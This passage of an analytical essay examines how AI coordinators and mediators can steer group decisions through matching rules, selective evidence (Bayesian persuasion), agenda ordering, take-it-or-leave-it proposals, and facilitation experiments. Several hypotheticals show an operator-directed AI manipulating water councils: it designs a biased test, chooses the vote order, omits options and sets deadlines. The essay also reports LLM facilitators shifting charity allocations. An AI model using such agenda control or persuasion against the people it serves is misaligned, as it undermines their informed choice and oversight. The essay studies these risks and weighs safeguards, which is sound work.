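A matching system can also have several possible solutions, and a detail that looks purely technical may determine which one it chooses. Suppose two engineers, Ada and Ben, are looking for jobs, and the northern and southern districts are each hiring one. Ada prefers the north and Ben prefers the south. The north prefers Ben and the south prefers Ada. All four would rather get their second choice than no match.

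A matching is stable if no engineer and district would both prefer each other to the partners they got. There are two stable matchings here. If Ada goes north and Ben goes south, both engineers get their first choice and both districts get their second. If Ada goes south and Ben goes north, both districts get their first choice and both engineers get their second.

The standard method for finding a stable matching is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley analysed in 1962. Each member of one side makes an offer to the first name on their list. Each member of the other side holds the best offer received so far and rejects the rest, and anyone rejected makes an offer to the next name on their list. If the engineers propose, Ada applies to the north, Ben applies to the south, and both engineers get their first choice. If the districts propose, both districts get their first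 choice instead. Whoever decides which side proposes therefore decides who gets their first choice, even though everyone submitted their own list and nobody has a reason to break the match.

The disadvantaged side can sometimes get a better result by leaving acceptable options off its lists. Suppose the districts propose and Ada lists only the north. She rejects the south's offer, so the south turns to Ben, who drops the north's offer for it. The north then turns to Ada, and both engineers get their first choice. But Ada needs to know a lot about other people's preferences to try this safely, because if the north had been able to keep Ben, she would have had no job.

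Medical students in the United States raised the same worry about a real matching system. The National Resident Matching Program fills about 20,000 posts for new doctors each year. It began in the early 1950s, replacing a market in which hospitals signed students up two years before they started work. By the mid-1990s many students believed that its algorithm, in which training programs proposed to students, favoured the training programs. Student organisations and Ralph Nader's Public Citizen campaigned for a change, and the matching program commissioned a new algorithm.

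In *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (1999), Roth and Peranson tested how much the change would matter by running both algorithms on the lists that people had submitted in 1987 and in each year from 1993 to 1996. Letting applicants propose changed the result for 14 to 21 applicants a year, or about one in a thousand, and for about one training program in two hundred. Over the five years, 65 of the 91 affected applicants did better and 26 did worse. In a simple market none of them would have done worse, but the real one has complications such as couples who want jobs near each other. In the separate match for thoracic surgery, the change would have affected only four applicants in five years.

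Roth and Peranson explain that the numbers are small because applicants list only programs that have interviewed them, and each can interview at only a small fraction of programs. They show that as a market grows while the number of interviews per person stays small, the set of stable matchings shrinks. For nearly all young doctors, then, the matching program had almost no choice to make, and it did not rule their lives through its choice of algorithm.

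Roth and Peranson caution that a change affecting few people can still have a large effect on each of them. A program may see little difference between its seventh and its seventeenth candidate, but an applicant knows whether she would rather live in Seattle or Miami. That argument helped persuade the matching program's board, which voted unanimously to let the applicants propose, a change that did employers little harm and was valuable to the few applicants it helped.

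The matching program also had no control over who interviewed whom. The Californian matching service chose at that earlier stage which introductions to suggest. The residency match is therefore good evidence that a coordinator can have very little discretion once people have submitted their preferences, but it is not evidence about a coordinator that decides whom people meet before they form those preferences.

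### Choosing what people learn

A coordinator can also influence which plan people accept by choosing what they find out about it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed how much influence this can give, even if the coordinator never lies and its audience reasons perfectly. In the paper's example, a prosecutor chooses which investigation to run and must report the full result to a judge.

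The same numbers fit the reservoir. Suppose the AI wants the councils to approve a new pipeline. Everyone agrees that the pipeline has a 30% chance of being worthwhile, and the councils will approve it if they think the chance is at least 50%. If the AI gives them no further information, they reject it. If the AI runs a fully accurate test, they approve it 30% of the time.

The AI can do better with a less accurate test. It designs a test that worthwhile pipelines always pass and bad pipelines pass three times in seven. Out of 100 such proposals, all 30 worthwhile ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 bad ones. A proposal that passes therefore has exactly a 50% chance of being worthwhile, so the councils approve it. They approve 60 of the 100 proposals, although they know that only 30 are worthwhile.

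The councils can know how the AI designed the test, and why, and still have good reason to approve every proposal that passes. Yet the test doesn't help them on average. If they had rejected all 100 proposals, they would have been right about the 70 bad ones. With the test, they are right about the 30 good ones and 40 of the bad ones, which is also 70. A fully accurate test would have made them right every time. Telling people how a coordinator selects its evidence doesn't necessarily protect them if they have no other source of evidence.

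The strategy works this well only if the AI fixes the test in advance and reports the result honestly. If it could quietly rerun a failed test or invent a pass, the councils would have less reason to believe it. *Bayesian Persuasion* proves that no other form of communication would benefit the persuader more. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies less credible sources, such as a central bank that sometimes publishes whatever a political leader wants, while the firms reading its reports can't tell when. An AI might be able to commit itself more easily than a human adviser, because its operator can publish the reporting rule and let outsiders check that the program follows it. That would make the AI's reports more trustworthy, but also make this kind of persuasion more effective.

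The AI must also control what the councils can learn. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of an unexpected witness, whose evidence the prosecutor would have to disclose even if it hurt his case. A pass leaves the councils exactly 50% confident in the pipeline, so even slight evidence against it from another source would lead them to reject it. If an independent engineer could test every proposal accurately, approvals would fall back to 30 in 100.

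The councils can protect themselves by being harder to convince. The highest approval rate the AI can achieve is the initial chance that a proposal is good divided by the chance the councils require, or 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60%. If they required 75%, the maximum would be 40%, and the AI's test would have to reject 60 of the 70 bad proposals. The AI also has to know what they require. Robertson studied a judge who minds a wrongful conviction more than she values a just verdict. The prosecutor could still gain even if she minded it extremely, but only if he didn't underestimate how much she minded. An AI that designed its test for a 50% requirement when the councils required 60% would get nothing approved.

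### Mediators for AI agents

Coordinators will increasingly deal with people's AI agents, which moves some of these choices to an earlier stage. In the 2026 position paper *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose bringing in a mediator while people are still deciding which agents to use. They treat that decision as a separate game because the best agent for one person often depends on which agents everyone else deploys. Their mediators can restrict the available agents, offer payments, recommend a combination of agents or control what people know.

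One of their examples closely resembles the two pumping plans. Two firms must choose whether their negotiating agents will use ordinary language or a structured format. If both choose ordinary language, the first firm gets 5 and the second gets 3. These payoffs are reversed if both choose the structured format, and each firm loses 2 if their choices differ. If a mediator tosses a fair coin and recommends the same option to both, each firm gets 4 on average.

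A mediator can also get the firms to choose ordinary language by promising a bonus worth 8 to whichever firm chooses it while the other does not. Ordinary language is then the best choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never pays. Madmon and Tennenholtz present this as a way to achieve coordination at no cost. But promising the same bonus for the structured format would produce (3, 5), so the mediator can decide which firm gets 5 without spending anything.

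A higher total can also hide who gains and who loses. In another of their examples, two parties choose models for contract bargaining, and one of them can add a tool that looks up market prices. Without a mediator, each ends up with 3.90. When the platform bans the tool, the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, which Madmon and Tennenholtz count as an improvement. But the party that lost the tool drops to 3.85, while the other rises to 4.62.

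Madmon and Tennenholtz also tested their approach on data from bargaining between language models, with two people each choosing among 13 models. Restricting both people to Google's Gemini models, except one older version, raised their combined payoff by about 11%. Recommending pairs of models, with vouchers for people who followed the recommendation, raised it by about 30%, at an expected cost of about a tenth of the original combined payoff. The first result depends on excluding the older Gemini model, because allowing it created a second equilibrium that was worse than having no restriction. The restriction would also benefit a platform that sells the permitted models. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that mediation can harm companies outside the game and suggest including those companies as players.

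They address concerns about fairness by building it into the mediator's objective, for example by requiring that nobody ends up worse off or by penalising unequal payoffs. Some such addition is necessary for the two pumping plans, because every λ gives the districts a total of 4, and an AI that only maximises the total has no basis for choosing among them. Penalising inequality selects the fair coin. Someone still has to decide that equal payoffs are the right goal, and the northern council might disagree if it served ten times as many people.

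The parties could instead choose the mediator themselves. In one version of *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for cooperation among language model agents, each agent designs a mediator that will act for any agent that delegates to it. The mediator takes the same action for all who delegate, based on how many do. The agents then vote by approving as many of the proposed mediators as they like, and a random draw settles any tie.

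A mediator of this kind could even solve the drought problem. Suppose it saves water for the districts only if all three delegate to it, in which case each gets 1. If one withdraws, the mediator stops saving for the other two and everyone gets 0, so no district gains by withdrawing. The AI needs no deposits or fines, but the councils have to let it operate their pumps.

For the choice between X and Y, the north would propose a mediator that always follows X, and the south would propose one that always follows Y. If each council approved only its own mediator, the random draw would have the same effect as a fair coin, and neither council would have to trust the AI to choose λ. But with three councils, two could approve a mediator that always assigns the night turn to the third.

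## Control of the agenda

Agenda control is the power to decide which options people consider, in what order, in what words and against what default. The councils can approve only the mediators that somebody has put on the ballot. If the AI compiles the ballot, it might leave out a mediator that rotates the night turn, on the grounds that rotation costs more. Every council would keep its full vote, and nobody would have given an order. The three premises put no limit on agenda control, because an agenda consists only of proposals, and people may vote against any of them.

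### Three faces of power

In a 1961 book about power in New Haven, Connecticut, the political scientist Robert Dahl looked at disputed public decisions and asked who got their way. A year later, in "Two Faces of Power", Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method overlooks disputes that never reach a decision. In a sentence quoted by the online course provider FutureLearn, they attribute power to anyone who "creates or reinforces barriers to the public airing of policy conflicts", whether consciously or not. A program that sorts complaints by topic could therefore have this kind of power even if nobody meant it to hide any of them.

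Steven Lukes added a third dimension of power in 1974. He thought Bachrach and Baratz were still looking for an actual conflict, in which somebody has a grievance and can't get a hearing. *Lukes on power* (2010) quotes his claim that the most effective use of power is "to prevent such conflict from arising in the first place". Power of this kind shapes what people believe and want, so they never form the grievance.

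Suppose the northern council has had the night turn for three years. If it asks for a change and the other two councils outvote it, it has lost openly, like the losing sides in the decisions Dahl studied. If the AI's consultation form has boxes only for water pressure and cost, the request may never come to a vote. And if the AI's briefings have always described the timetable as a matter of engineering, the council may not think to ask for a change.

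The last case is the hardest to prove, because an observer has to establish what the council would otherwise have wanted. Lukes believed that evidence could support or refute such claims, and experiments can sometimes show what people would have thought without the influence. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that adding an AI summary to a page of search results moved readers' attitudes and policy support towards the summary's position. Control over the options is easier to study, because people's preferences can stay fixed while someone else changes the agenda.

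### A vote that any plan can win

Suppose the three districts, A, B and C, are choosing between three drought plans: a new pipeline (x), leak repairs (y) and limits on watering gardens (z).

| District | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | y | z |
| B | y | z | x |
| C | z | x | y |

A and C prefer x to y, A and B prefer y to z, and B and C prefer z to x. Each plan therefore beats one of the others by two votes to one and loses to the third. If the councils vote on two plans and then put the winner against the remaining one, the AI can produce any result by choosing the order:

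- To get the pipeline, it starts with y against z. The winner, y, then loses to x.
- To get leak repairs, it starts with x against z. The winner, z, then loses to y.
- To get limits on gardens, it starts with x against y. The winner, x, then loses to z.

The wording of a question can have the same effect. Suppose the AI first asks whether to adopt one plan, and each council says yes only if that plan is its favourite. Two councils will always say no. If the question is "Shall we limit garden watering?", the refusal leaves the pipeline and leak repairs, and the pipeline wins. Asking first about the pipeline leads to leak repairs, and asking first about leak repairs leads to limits on garden watering.

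So far the councils have voted for whichever option they liked better at each step. B could do better by looking ahead. When the AI starts with y against z, B can see that its favourite, y, would win but then lose to its last choice, x. If B votes for z instead, z wins the first vote and then beats x. But this doesn't protect the councils from an AI that expects it. When everybody looks ahead, the winner is whichever plan beats the one held back for the second vote, so an AI that wants the pipeline holds back y.

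### How far an agenda setter can reach

The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that this problem extends well beyond three options. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey 1976) considers policies that differ in more than one respect, such as how much water to save and who should pay. Except in rare arrangements of preferences, no policy then beats all the others. An agenda setter, who controls the proposals, can lead voters from almost any starting point to almost any other through a series of majority votes. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extends the result to a much wider range of preferences. The agenda setter can even reach outcomes that everyone likes less than some alternative.

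In a simple case, two rounds of voting are enough. Suppose councils A, B and C share a grant of 90 units equally, and the AI's goal is to give A nearly all of it. The AI first proposes 45 for A, 45 for B and nothing for C, and A and B vote for that. It then proposes 89 for A, nothing for B and 1 for C. A and C vote for this, since C would otherwise get nothing.

McKelvey's theorem assumes that voters are myopic, meaning they judge each proposal as if it were the last. It also assumes an agenda setter who knows their preferences and can propose anything in any order. B could have saved the equal split by looking one step ahead and voting against the first proposal. Voters would then have compared the second proposal with 30 units each, and B and C would have voted it down.

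Voters' foresight does narrow what a setter can obtain if she has to announce the whole sequence of proposals in advance. Option A "covers" option B if a majority prefers A to B and every option that beats A also beats B. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) explain that such a setter can't obtain anything that the initial default covers, which often rules out many options. They then ask what happens if the setter can wait for each result before choosing her next proposal.

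Their example amounts to adding a fourth plan, w, to the districts' cycle. Suppose that under w the AI's operator takes over the pumps for a fee. A ranks the plans x, y, z, w; B ranks them y, z, w, x; and C ranks them z, w, x, y. All three prefer z to w. The default is z. The operator, who controls the AI's proposals, likes w best, followed by x, y and z.

If the councils look ahead and the AI has to fix its sequence, the best it can get for its operator is x. But suppose it can adapt, and it has three rounds. In each round it proposes whichever plan the operator likes best among those that a majority prefers to the current default. One can work out the result by starting from the end:

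1. In the last round, a default of z would give way to y, y would give way to x, and x would give way to w.
2. With two rounds left, a default of z would therefore end in x, and a default of y would end in w.
3. In the first round the AI proposes y. The councils know that accepting y will end in w and rejecting it will end in x. B and C prefer w to x, so they accept.

The councils end up with a plan that all three like less than the original, though none of them has miscalculated. Ali and colleagues prove that an agenda setter with enough rounds always gets her favourite outcome if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. This condition generally holds when policies have three or more dimensions, or when the setter can add side payments. Three rounds are enough when side payments are allowed and decisions are made by majority vote.

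This procedure resembles Forethought's sketch of fast facilitation, in which the system also revises its proposals round by round. A system that has interviewed everyone in private also knows their preferences better than most human chairs do. But the setter in the model has a favourite outcome, and a facilitator may not. Whether a given AI has one depends on what its operator has told it to pursue, and the councils can't infer that from each revision winning a majority.

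Other theorists have found more reassuring limits. Feld, Grofman and Miller show that it is much easier to move a series of votes towards the centre of opinion than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the centre. *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) considers voting on one dimension at a time. If three councils want to cut water use by 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and each prefers figures closer to its own, 20 per cent wins whatever the order of the votes. The order can matter again if the AI combines the size of the cut with the question of who pays for it. According to Ali and colleagues, a setter gains from such bundling even if people had already settled the extra question.

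The setter's influence also depends on the voting procedure. Much of the work on voters who look ahead assumes that each new proposal competes with the winner of the previous vote. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that committees, including those in the United States Congress, often vote in other ways, and that a setter who can use all the common procedures regains influence even over these voters.

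### Committees in practice

Charles Plott and Michael Levine were able to study agenda control in a large flying club they belonged to, as they describe in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). The members were to decide the size and make-up of the club's fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Preliminary meetings had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about those. Plott and Levine had their own preferences about the aircraft and were in a position to shape the agenda.

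They concluded from their research, which also included laboratory committees, that within a range of circumstances it seems possible to control a group's decision through the agenda alone. They didn't know how wide that range was, or exactly which principles explained the influence. Agenda control is also hard to avoid. The club couldn't compare several hundred fleets two at a time in a single meeting, so somebody had to group them or leave some out.

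An agenda setter has much less influence when a stable outcome exists. Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, ran committees under ordinary majority rule and under a closed rule, which limits what members may propose. The core is the set of options that no group with enough power under the rules to change the outcome would want to leave, and it predicted the committees' choices fairly well in both cases.

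In an experiment by Fischbacher and Schudy, reported in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, committees voted on a known series of proposals, and in some committees a chair chose the order. The chairs arranged the agenda in their own favour. Other members punished them only weakly, because chairs returned support more often than ordinary members did. An AI that has no vote couldn't return support in this way, so the councils might be less forgiving if they noticed it abusing its control of the agenda.

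### Take it or leave it

An agenda setter can have considerable power even with a single proposal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) describes a public body that wants to spend as much as possible. Only this body can propose a budget, which needs majority approval. If voters reject the proposal, spending goes to a fallback level set by law.

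Suppose residents of the three districts vote on an annual levy for maintaining the reservoir. The median resident wants a levy of 50, and as many residents want less than that as want more. She dislikes a levy above 50 as much as one equally far below it. If the levy will be 20 when the proposal fails, she will accept any proposal up to 80, which is as far above 50 as 20 is below it. Everyone who wants more than 50 will also vote yes, so a levy of 80 passes.

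In general, if the median resident wants m and the fallback q is lower than that, the highest levy the proposer can get is 2m − q:

| Fallback | Highest levy that passes | Distance from the median resident's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 30 |
| 40 | 60 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |

A worse fallback gives the proposer more power because residents lose more by voting no. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can get voters to spend on the new one, although the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters will approve a replacement even though every one of them would prefer a cheaper one.

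The model also implies, awkwardly for premise 1, that a coordinator with no power to compel can take more from people than one with a limited power to compel, if nothing gets done without its proposal. If the reservoir's operator may not collect anything without a vote, the fallback is 0 and the operator can get 100. If the law let the operator impose a levy of 40 without a vote, the most it could get by a vote would be 60, and the median resident would be much better off. Romer and Rosenthal point out that most voters may gain when the proposer can impose some tax without their approval.

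School budget votes in Oregon provided a test. School boards needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal limit, which depended on what the district had spent around 1916. If voters refused, spending fell back to that limit, which in many districts was zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this change sharply reduced boards' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with a low fallback.

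The calculation of 80 depends on the strong assumptions that the proposer knows what residents want and that residents believe no better offer will follow. Rosenthal (2012) acknowledges in *The Setter Model* that the model imposes a very restrictive structure on politics. An AI coordinator could meet these conditions more often than a school board, because it may have asked people how much they would accept and may be the only system that can draft a workable plan before the deadline.

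### What an AI decides before the vote

Even when people have told an AI exactly what they want, it may still have to choose how to combine their preferences. Suppose the northern council rates one drought plan 10 and the southern council rates it 3, while both rate another plan 6. A rule that picks the highest total favors the first plan, but a rule that picks the best result for the less satisfied council favors the second. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) gave three language models many cases like this, where two people had rated five options and the two rules picked different winners.

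When the request didn't specify who should choose the rule, the models recommended one option 93 to 98 per cent of the time. They could all apply either rule perfectly when told to, but without that instruction they differed in how often their recommendations matched each rule. The choice of model therefore affected the outcome, although nobody had decided that it should. When the users said they wanted to decide how to trade off their preferences, the models almost never recommended an option. They explained which option each rule would favour and asked the users to choose.

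The AI also makes a choice when it clusters opinions. If 100 residents send in ideas for the drought, 40 might want leak repairs, 25 limits on gardens, 20 higher prices for heavy users and 15 limits on factories. The AI could report four clusters, with leak repairs first, or combine the last three under "use less water", which would then lead by 60 to 40. Both reports would be accurate. *Agora* (2026) notes a concern in earlier research that using language models to cluster and summarise public comments could concentrate the power to interpret them.

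*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested the summaries themselves. It collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated a summary, including how well it represented them. The study used these ratings to train an automatic judge, which it applied to summaries by 18 language models. The models tended to under-represent minority positions, and the order in which they received the opinions affected the result. Having a second general-purpose model check the summaries would be a weak remedy, because such models' ratings never correlated above 0.4 with people's ratings.

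Speaking order can also matter. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), AI agents representing different personas discussed how to divide a budget. Agents that spoke later had significantly more influence on the group's final budget, which was closer to what their personas had wanted. A coordinator that sets the speaking order could therefore favour someone without altering anyone's words.

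Deciding when talks end may be the least noticeable of these powers. According to Ali and colleagues, an agenda setter does best with a moderate number of rounds. With only one round, she can't lead people step by step to the outcome she prefers, and with no time limit, they can always reopen the result. She therefore benefits from an excuse to set a deadline. An AI sets a deadline when it announces that the councils have reached agreement and stops taking comments.

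None of this means that the councils would be better off without an AI, because they are usually choosing between different ways of controlling an agenda. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that language models can summarise thousands of contributions at little extra cost per person, work that otherwise requires teams of trained facilitators. Those facilitators also have to choose what to include, and comments that nobody has time to read stay off the agenda, as do those a model leaves out.

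### Which safeguards work

Publishing the agenda in advance helps if the AI then has to keep to it. In the example with four plans, a fixed sequence meant that the best plan the AI could get for its operator was x instead of w. But x was still the operator's second choice, and only the councils' default, z, ruled out w. The AI could also publish how each plan does against each of the others. If one plan beats all the rest, the councils can ask why they aren't adopting it. If the majorities form a cycle, everyone can at least see that the order will decide the result.

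Drawing the order at random removes the power to choose it. In the original cycle, x, y and z then each have a one in three chance of winning. The AI could still influence the odds by adding plans to the list. Suppose it adds w and draws an order for all four plans at random, and the councils vote for the plan they prefer at each step. The chance that y wins rises from 4 in 12 to 5 in 12, while the chances for x and z each fall to 3 in 12. An AI that favoured leak repairs could improve their chances by adding a plan that was unlikely to win.

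Rival drafts work best when the options lie along a single scale. If anybody can propose an alternative to the levy of 80, somebody will propose 50, which beats every other figure, and the setter loses their power, at least for that vote. When majority preferences form a cycle, though, some draft always beats the current one, so whoever makes the last proposal or closes the discussion has the advantage. Romer and Rosenthal doubt that ordinary majority rule is always better than a controlled agenda, because a controlled agenda at least produces a decision.

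A right to add options deals most directly with the second face of power. The northern council could put a rotating night turn on the ballot even if the AI had left it out. The right is less useful to people who don't know what is missing, and it can make the list too long to vote on. One remedy for a long list is to require a shortlist that represents opinions in proportion. *Habermolt* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues on choosing sets of statements with guarantees of proportionality. Roughly, if a shortlist has five places, any group making up a fifth of the participants and sharing a view should find that view on it. Somebody still has to judge which statements express the view, and if an AI does so, it keeps some of its power over the shortlist. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends investing in standards for preserving minority voices and certifying that algorithms are transparent,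 which could make those judgements easier to check.

A veto protects people more than any of these measures. If every council had to agree to each change, the AI could never have moved them from z to w, because C would have refused the first step to y. But a veto also gives power to whoever is content with the default, so a district that wasted water last year could block every drought plan. Improving the default is often a better protection, as it was in Oregon. If last year's timetable and budget stay in force whenever the councils reject a proposal, the AI can't get a bad plan approved by letting the old one lapse.

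The councils can also keep the choice of rule for themselves, and Du's results suggest that telling the AI this may be enough to make it ask them which rule to use. If they disagree about the rule, somebody has to put the options to a vote in some order. The councils could draw lots for that job or take turns chairing.

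## Experiments on AI mediators and facilitators

Theorists of agenda control mostly study agenda setters who want a particular outcome. Developers usually tell an AI facilitator to be neutral, so only experiments can show whether it changes what groups decide. A facilitator steers a group when it causes a measurable change in what the group decides, whether or not anyone intended it.

### The Habermas Machine

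Google DeepMind developed the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, to write statements that people with different views could all endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, mostly in groups of five.

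The participants never talk to each other directly. The system works more like a human mediator who meets each side in private:

1. Each person writes a short paragraph giving their opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, giving everyone equal weight, and the system shows the group the drafts that do best.
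4. The participants rank those drafts themselves, and each person writes a private critique of the winner.
5. The system uses the critiques to write new drafts. The participants rank these too, then choose between the old winner and the new one.

People vote on the statements, but only on drafts that have already done well in an election where the system predicted their votes.

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues gave 75 groups a sixth member, chosen at random, who also wrote a statement for the group. These mediators received instructions and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were usually longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more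 informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the group's opinions. The human mediators were not professionals and had no round of critiques to work from.

The process also left groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of people on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger side, so a group split three to two scores 20. Scores rose by about 8 points on average, but didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. Opinions converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the private mediation may matter more than whether an AI does it.

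The minority made up 29% of a group on average. The machine's first statements gave minority views a weight of 0.29, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques. People's own opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20 to 26%.

In a virtual citizens' assembly, 200 people chosen to represent the British population used the system to discuss nine questions. On five of them, opinion shifted in a consistent direction across groups. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. Tessler and colleagues checked whether the AI might have caused the shifts by writing slanted statements. They found no significant link between how far a group's statements leaned to one side and how many of its members moved that way. But this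 test could miss a statement that took neither side but gave one of them better arguments. Because every group used the AI, the results also don't show how far people would have moved with a human mediator.

### Participation, deliberation and equality

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, considers what such a system could do for democracy. It starts from a problem posed by the political scientist James Fishkin, that mass participation, careful deliberation and political equality are hard to achieve together. A national vote includes everyone and counts them equally, but nobody has to deliberate. An online forum can include many people and a lot of argument, but organised groups may dominate it. A citizens' assembly can give its members time to deliberate and an equal voice, but has room for very few people.

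An AI mediator can draft a statement in seconds, which could make deliberation available to more people. In principle it could draft one for hundreds of participants, although the groups in the Habermas Machine experiments never had more than five people.

Equality depends on each part of the system. The model that predicts people's rankings may be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English. Their simulated votes would then be less likely to match their real opinions, even though the system counts every vote equally. Designers could also change the voting rule to give minorities more influence, so somebody has to decide how much.

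An AI could help people find sources for their claims during deliberation, but the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. If participants are misinformed, its statement may repeat their errors. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests that human mediators could edit the machine's drafts before showing them to the group. It also warns against unfairly silencing minority views.

### Dividing money among charities

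Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, studied AI facilitators that joined live group chats. Their two studies had 879 participants in total, in groups of three, and about 3% of people took part twice. The groups helped divide $7,200 of real donations among nine charities.

Each group had three rounds, with three different charities in each. The members first individually chose how to split the money among the charities, then discussed it for five minutes, then chose again. Groups that agreed more had more influence on where the money went, so everyone had a reason to agree.

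The first study, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. All three had the same brief instructions to help the group reach agreement. The second study, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared two strategies with having no facilitator. The summarising facilitator restated people's views and pointed out where they agreed or differed. The principles-based facilitator looked for specific problems, such as a silent member or a hasty agreement, and tried to correct them. The second study had these average results:

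| | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in consensus after discussion (0–100 scale) | 7.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance) in members' number of messages | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Change in share for Global Fund for Women (percentage points) | – | −3.8 | −5.5 |

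The facilitators did not significantly improve consensus, but there was little room for improvement. Without a facilitator, at least half of the groups already had a perfect score of 100 after their discussion.

Some of the money did go to different charities. Global Fund for Women, which supports women's organisations around the world, received less with either facilitator. The loss of 5.5 percentage points is about a sixth of the 33% each charity would get from an equal split. In the first study, the International Fund for Animal Welfare received more when Gemini was the facilitator. That result is harder to interpret because every group there had a facilitator, so the baseline without one has to come from the second study.

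Parisi and colleagues describe the steering results as exploratory. They had planned to study consensus and chose the number of groups for that purpose, using stricter statistical thresholds to allow for several comparisons. For the individual charities, they report ordinary t-tests. Nine charities and two strategies give 18 comparisons, and about one would probably look significant at the 5% level by chance.

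The result for Global Fund for Women is stronger than that. If the facilitators had no effect, a difference this large would appear less than once in a thousand tests, which meets even a threshold of 0.05 ÷ 18, or about 0.003. Each group considered each charity only once, so the comparison involves roughly 75 groups per condition. But three people who have just agreed on a split don't provide three independent pieces of evidence, and a test that treated them as independent would overstate the certainty of the result. The finding justifies another experiment designed to look for steering, but the exact figure of 5.5 points may not replicate.

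The transcripts suggest how a facilitator could steer a group without trying to. Parisi and colleagues noticed that facilitators often repeated the splits people had proposed, including unusual ones, which may have made those splits seem more important or legitimate. In one group, a member proposed giving 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to a charity for orphans. Another had given everything to the animal charities but was willing to change. The facilitator, Gemini, repeated both splits and asked whether the group wanted to leave the orphans with nothing. When the first member said that would be fine too, Gemini proposed 50%, 50% and 0%. It also asked if anyone wanted to argue for a small share for the orphans. Nobody did, and all three members accepted the proposal.

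GPT-5 mini sometimes went further. In one discussion it listed three possible splits before anyone had suggested one, and a member picked from the list. This is a very direct form of agenda control. In the second study, the allocation of money still shifted even though the facilitators had instructions not to introduce their own ideas.

Facilitators repeating unusual proposals might explain why the largest shifts were in the charities people disagreed about most. It doesn't explain why Global Fund for Women lost money under both strategies, since an unusual proposal can be high or low. The experiment didn't test this explanation separately, for example by preventing some facilitators from repeating numbers.

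### Feeling included and taking part

Participants in the second study generally preferred having a facilitator. When explaining why, they mentioned inclusion in 90 comments about the summarising facilitator and 106 about the principles-based one. One person wrote that the facilitator "made sure everyone was heard". Yet participants contributed about as unequally as before, measured by the number of messages each wrote, and they wrote slightly fewer messages overall. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

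However, not all participants shared this illusion. The comments about inclusion came from people who had already said they preferred a facilitator. When all participants rated each round separately, they felt no more heard with a facilitator than without one. Counting messages is also a crude way to measure inclusion, because a person who writes once and changes the result has more influence than one who writes five times and is ignored.

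Facilitators can increase participation in some settings. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 281 groups of five discuss which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. Every member knew some facts that others lacked. Some groups had a facilitator, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or an untrained human participant. Both kinds of facilitator had the same core instructions, which were to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of the pros and cons.

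In 61% of the groups with the AI facilitator, every member contributed at least one new fact. The figure was 47% with a human facilitator and 39% with none, though the differences were only just statistically significant. The AI may have done better because it called on individual members more often, in 68% of its messages compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages.

### Decisions with a right answer

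The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. Alsobay and colleagues designed the task so that all the facts together favoured one city, while the facts each member started with favoured another. The best city won in 23% of groups with an AI facilitator, 30% with a human facilitator and 31% with none. These differences could easily be due to chance.

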